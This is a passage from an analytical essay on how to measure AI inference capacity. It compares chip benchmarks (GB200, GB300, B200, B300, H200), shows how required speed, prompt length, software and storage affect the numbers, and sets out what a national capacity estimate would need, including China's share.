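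In these tests, memory bandwidth seems to matter as much as the theory predicts. A GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic and 54% more memory than a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth. In an AgentX test with the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis measured only 17% more tokens per second from each GB300 than from each GB200.

The nearest check on the 25-fold lead over the H100 is a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 only 1.4, a ratio of 41. Since the H200 is better at inference than the H100, 25 looks plausible and perhaps low. But a ratio like this can change a lot with the required speed, because the older chip can barely meet that speed.

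SemiAnalysis's *AI Inference Overview* for July 2026 shows how much the required speed matters for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures are in output tokens per second per GPU.

| Speed each user must get | B200 | B300 | B300 compared with B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens per second | 255 | 247 | −3% |
| 100 tokens per second | 117 | 193 | +65% |

An index calculated at 75 tokens per second would rate the two chips about equal, while one calculated at 100 would rate the B300 much higher. Part of the difference may come from software, since the two chips ran different serving programs.

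Prompt length matters even more. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could produce 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000-token prompts.

### Software and the rest of the machine

Software can change a chip's measured speed more than a new generation of hardware does. SemiAnalysis' *Articles* page advertises a "100x performance improvement in 26 Days" for DeepSeek V4. Gains that large come soon after a model's release, before anyone has tuned the software for it, but mature systems improve too. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that software doubled Nvidia's throughput on the same hardware.

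Better software can even reverse a ranking. In November doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reported that the company's tuned software made B200s faster on AgentX than any comparable published GB300 setup and reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a popular open serving program. doubleAI has an interest in the result, and someone could presumably tune the GB300s as well. Still, an index made in November may describe chips poorly by the following spring.

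Equipment outside the accelerators also affects capacity. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which a server with eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens when it could keep old conversations on shared flash storage. Without that storage, 60% of its prompt processing repeated earlier work. Agents also need CPUs to run their tools. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London measure the time this takes. The researchers reject single rankings because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

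Adding up memory bandwidth would be simpler than the Index and would need no assumed workload, but it fails for chips that keep the model in on-chip memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chip, which can move data at 150 terabytes per second but would count as zero because it has no external high-bandwidth memory.

### What a national total would need

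Nobody appears to have published national totals of inference capacity. Epoch AI's May estimate covers Nvidia's Blackwell racks worldwide, and its customs-based explorer gives each country's share of computing power. The calculation itself would be easy:

national inference capacity = sum over chip models of (number in the country × score per chip)

Getting the data is the hard part. An analyst would need the number of chips of each model in each country, which customs records don't give. The analyst would also need to know how the chips are linked, since 100,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs score 100,000 in large racks but about 53,000 in eight-GPU servers. Every common chip would need a score based on measured speeds. InferenceX's list of chips includes Google's TPU7x and an OpenAI chip but not the H20, Huawei's Ascend chips or Amazon's Trainium, so the measurements are weakest for China. To estimate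 how many users a country could serve, the analyst would also have to subtract the chips that are busy training models.

China's share of the world's AI computing power could be higher or lower if measured by inference capacity. Its H20s are much better at inference than you would expect from their FLOP/s, but American companies have bought far more of the large Blackwell racks, which gain even more from this measure. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. Its share would be 18% if its hardware had twice as much inference capacity per H100e as everyone else's, and 5% if it had half as much.
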